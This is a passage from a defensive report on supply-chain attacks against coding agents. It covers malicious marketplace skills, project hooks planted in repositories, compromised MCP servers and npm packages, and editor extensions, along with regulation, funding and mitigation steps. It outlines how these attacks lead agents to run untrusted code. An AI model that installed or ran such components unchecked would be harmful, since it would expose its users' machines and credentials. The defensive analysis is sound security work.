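Most of the package measures have a counterpart for coding agents, and a small number of companies could turn each one on.

| Protection | Status in December 2026 | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Project hooks off until approved | Codex shows the user each new hook; Claude Code asks once about the whole folder | Agent makers |
| Tool servers pinned to a version | Not required; many start commands fetch the newest version | Agent makers, server authors and the maintainers of the MCP standard |
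| Skill lockfiles | Vercel's installer writes one, but restoring skills from it is experimental | Vercel, agent makers and marketplaces |
| Publisher identity | Some marketplaces verify publishers; others list any public skill they find | Marketplaces |
| Waiting periods for extensions | Two hours by default in VS Code, with exceptions; Cursor was still updating extensions automatically in October | Microsoft, Cursor and other editor makers |
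| Sandbox on by default | On in Codex; optional in Claude Code; available in GitHub Copilot | Agent makers; employers can require it |

Publisher identity checks are already late by the same test. In early 2026 the OpenClaw marketplace required no formal review or signing before publication, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and 335 of them came from a single campaign. The total had reached 824 by mid-February. Identity checks might not have kept the campaign out, but they would have made it harder to publish hundreds of skills.

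Hook approval is also late, at least outside Codex. The Miasma attackers put start commands in 121 repositories. Codex's review of each hook shows that a more careful design works. VS Code has since changed its trust question, and GitHub (2026) says developers can now browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it. This makes it easier to say no, but the answer still covers the whole folder.

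Version pinning for tool servers can still come early. The dforge-mcp attack was small, and CloudSEK found no evidence that it had compromised any organization. An agent could refuse to start a server whose command doesn't name an exact version, and offer to fill in the current one. This wouldn't lock the server's own dependencies, but it would stop the agent from automatically running a newly published version of the server. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* mentions a tool called MCPShield that goes further by recording hashes of server configurations in a lockfile, which reveals later changes.

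Skill lockfiles are in a similar position. The OpenClaw campaign consisted of new malicious skills, which a lockfile would have recorded but not blocked. Lockfiles would help if someone took over a popular skill and changed it, and no large attack of that kind has happened yet.

On June 3, 16 days after the Nx Console attack, Microsoft began delaying automatic updates of VS Code extensions by two hours. That delay would have covered both periods when the malicious version was available. But two hours is short, and Reddit users complained that compromises have sometimes taken days or weeks to find. NT Compatible reports that administrators can set a longer delay.

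InfoQ calls it strange that the delay doesn't apply to trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, whose extensions are the most valuable targets. The May attacks support this criticism. The day after the Nx Console attack, attackers published three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI within 35 minutes. One suggestion in the Reddit discussion was to release each update to 5% of users first, then to larger groups over several days. Some people would still get the malware, but far fewer than under an instant release.

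Sandboxing can also still come early for many users. The largest attacks so far mostly ran as ordinary programs outside any agent's sandbox, so they aren't evidence of a failure to provide one. GitHub (2026) made local sandboxes generally available for Copilot on October 7 at no extra cost. They can restrict access to files, networks and Git credentials. Where the setup supports it, they can also cover local MCP servers, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover. Companies can require the sandbox and set rules that developers can't weaken.

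Many of the newest controls are only for companies. GitHub has released a public preview of a setting that lets administrators limit which plugins people install in Copilot CLI and VS Code. In November, GitHub also let them require that skills, hooks, MCP servers and extensions all come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* (2026). Developers working alone get neither control unless they set up something similar themselves, and the history of npm suggests that few will.

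### Official guidance and law

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published *Principles for Package Repository Security*, which describes levels of maturity for registries. At the basic level, a registry supports multi-factor login and lets researchers report vulnerabilities. At the middle level, it requires multi-factor login for critical packages. At the top level, it requires multi-factor login for all maintainers and supports build provenance.

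The principles are voluntary and concern package registries, but most would fit a skill marketplace with few changes, since a marketplace also has publisher accounts, popular items and vulnerability reports. Marketplaces that only link to skills on GitHub would need an extra rule that ties each listing to a fixed commit.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security requirements for products with digital components sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Most of the other requirements, including checks on third-party components, take effect in December 2027.

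A coding agent that a company sells and customers install is probably a product under the Act, so companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor would have to report. The Act's coverage of marketplaces is less clear. It normally doesn't cover a hobbyist's free skill, and a website that only lists other people's skills may not be a product. The reporting duty also can't stop a fast attack, because the law allows a day for the first warning. dforge-mcp's malicious version was the latest release for 36 minutes, and the malicious Axios versions were available for about three hours.

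*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* also cites Article 17 of the EU's AI Act as a reason to manage the risk from skills. That article applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and an ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system.

Government work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it began an initiative on agent standards. Singapore's voluntary governance framework for agents, also published in January, advises organizations to limit what an agent can access. None of this requires a marketplace to check who publishes a skill or to keep a fixed copy of it.

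### Who pays for review?

PyPI had one full-time safety employee in 2026, and outside funding for open-source security is modest. OpenSSF (2025) awarded $663,000 to technical initiatives in 2025. That would be about $21,000 each if spread evenly over its 32 initiatives, much less than one engineer's salary.

Companies increasingly pay to protect their own installs instead. In October, GitHub (2026) introduced a package firewall that sits between the registry and the machines or coding agents installing from it. It can enforce a waiting period, check packages against known malware, and block releases with weaker provenance than earlier ones. It supports only npm packages and is available only to GitHub's Enterprise Cloud customers, who will pay by usage after a free preview. The firewall combines several of the measures in the grid, but GitHub also owns npm and could turn on a waiting period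 there for everyone.

Reviewing marketplace skills would cost less than their number suggests. Scanners flagged 23% of the skills on Skills.sh, or about 20,000 of 86,800. At ten minutes per flagged skill, the backlog would take about 3,300 hours, less than two years of work for one person. New and changed skills would add to this, and a ten-minute review won't expose a careful attack. Still, a company that makes money from coding agents could easily afford it. Agent makers are the obvious ones to fund the reviews, because skills make their products more useful and a bad skill harms their customers. Vercel runs Skills.sh, but ClawHub serves an open-source agent and may depend on volunteers, as PyPI does.

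### What an organization can do now

An organization that is adopting coding agents doesn't have to wait for any of these companies or governments. Each of these steps would have helped with at least one attack in the grid:

- Set a waiting period of at least a day in every package manager, for the whole computer where possible, and allow exceptions for urgent security fixes. This would have stopped the malicious Axios and TanStack versions.
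- Lengthen VS Code's extension delay, and turn off automatic extension updates in editors that have no delay. Nx Console reached a GitHub employee within minutes.
- Add MCP servers to a project's own dependencies and start them from there. A team that had locked dforge-mcp to an older version would not have run the malicious one.
- Upgrade to npm 12 and have a person approve install scripts, so that an agent can't do it alone. The Axios attack depended on a postinstall script that Axios didn't need.
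- Require a named reviewer for any change to hooks, agent settings, instruction files or editor tasks. The Miasma commit looked like a routine dependency update.
- Run agents in a sandbox that also covers their MCP servers, and keep publishing and GitHub credentials out of it. The attack on GitHub began with a token that the TanStack malware had taken from a developer's computer.
- Turn on staged publishing for any packages the organization releases, and send an alert for every new version. TanStack's maintainers learned of their own malicious releases from outsiders, devtake reports.
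- Have a person check the name, age and publisher of each new package before an agent installs it. The other measures would have done little against indexed-btree, but a reviewer might have asked why the project needed a recent copy of sorted-btree from an unknown author.
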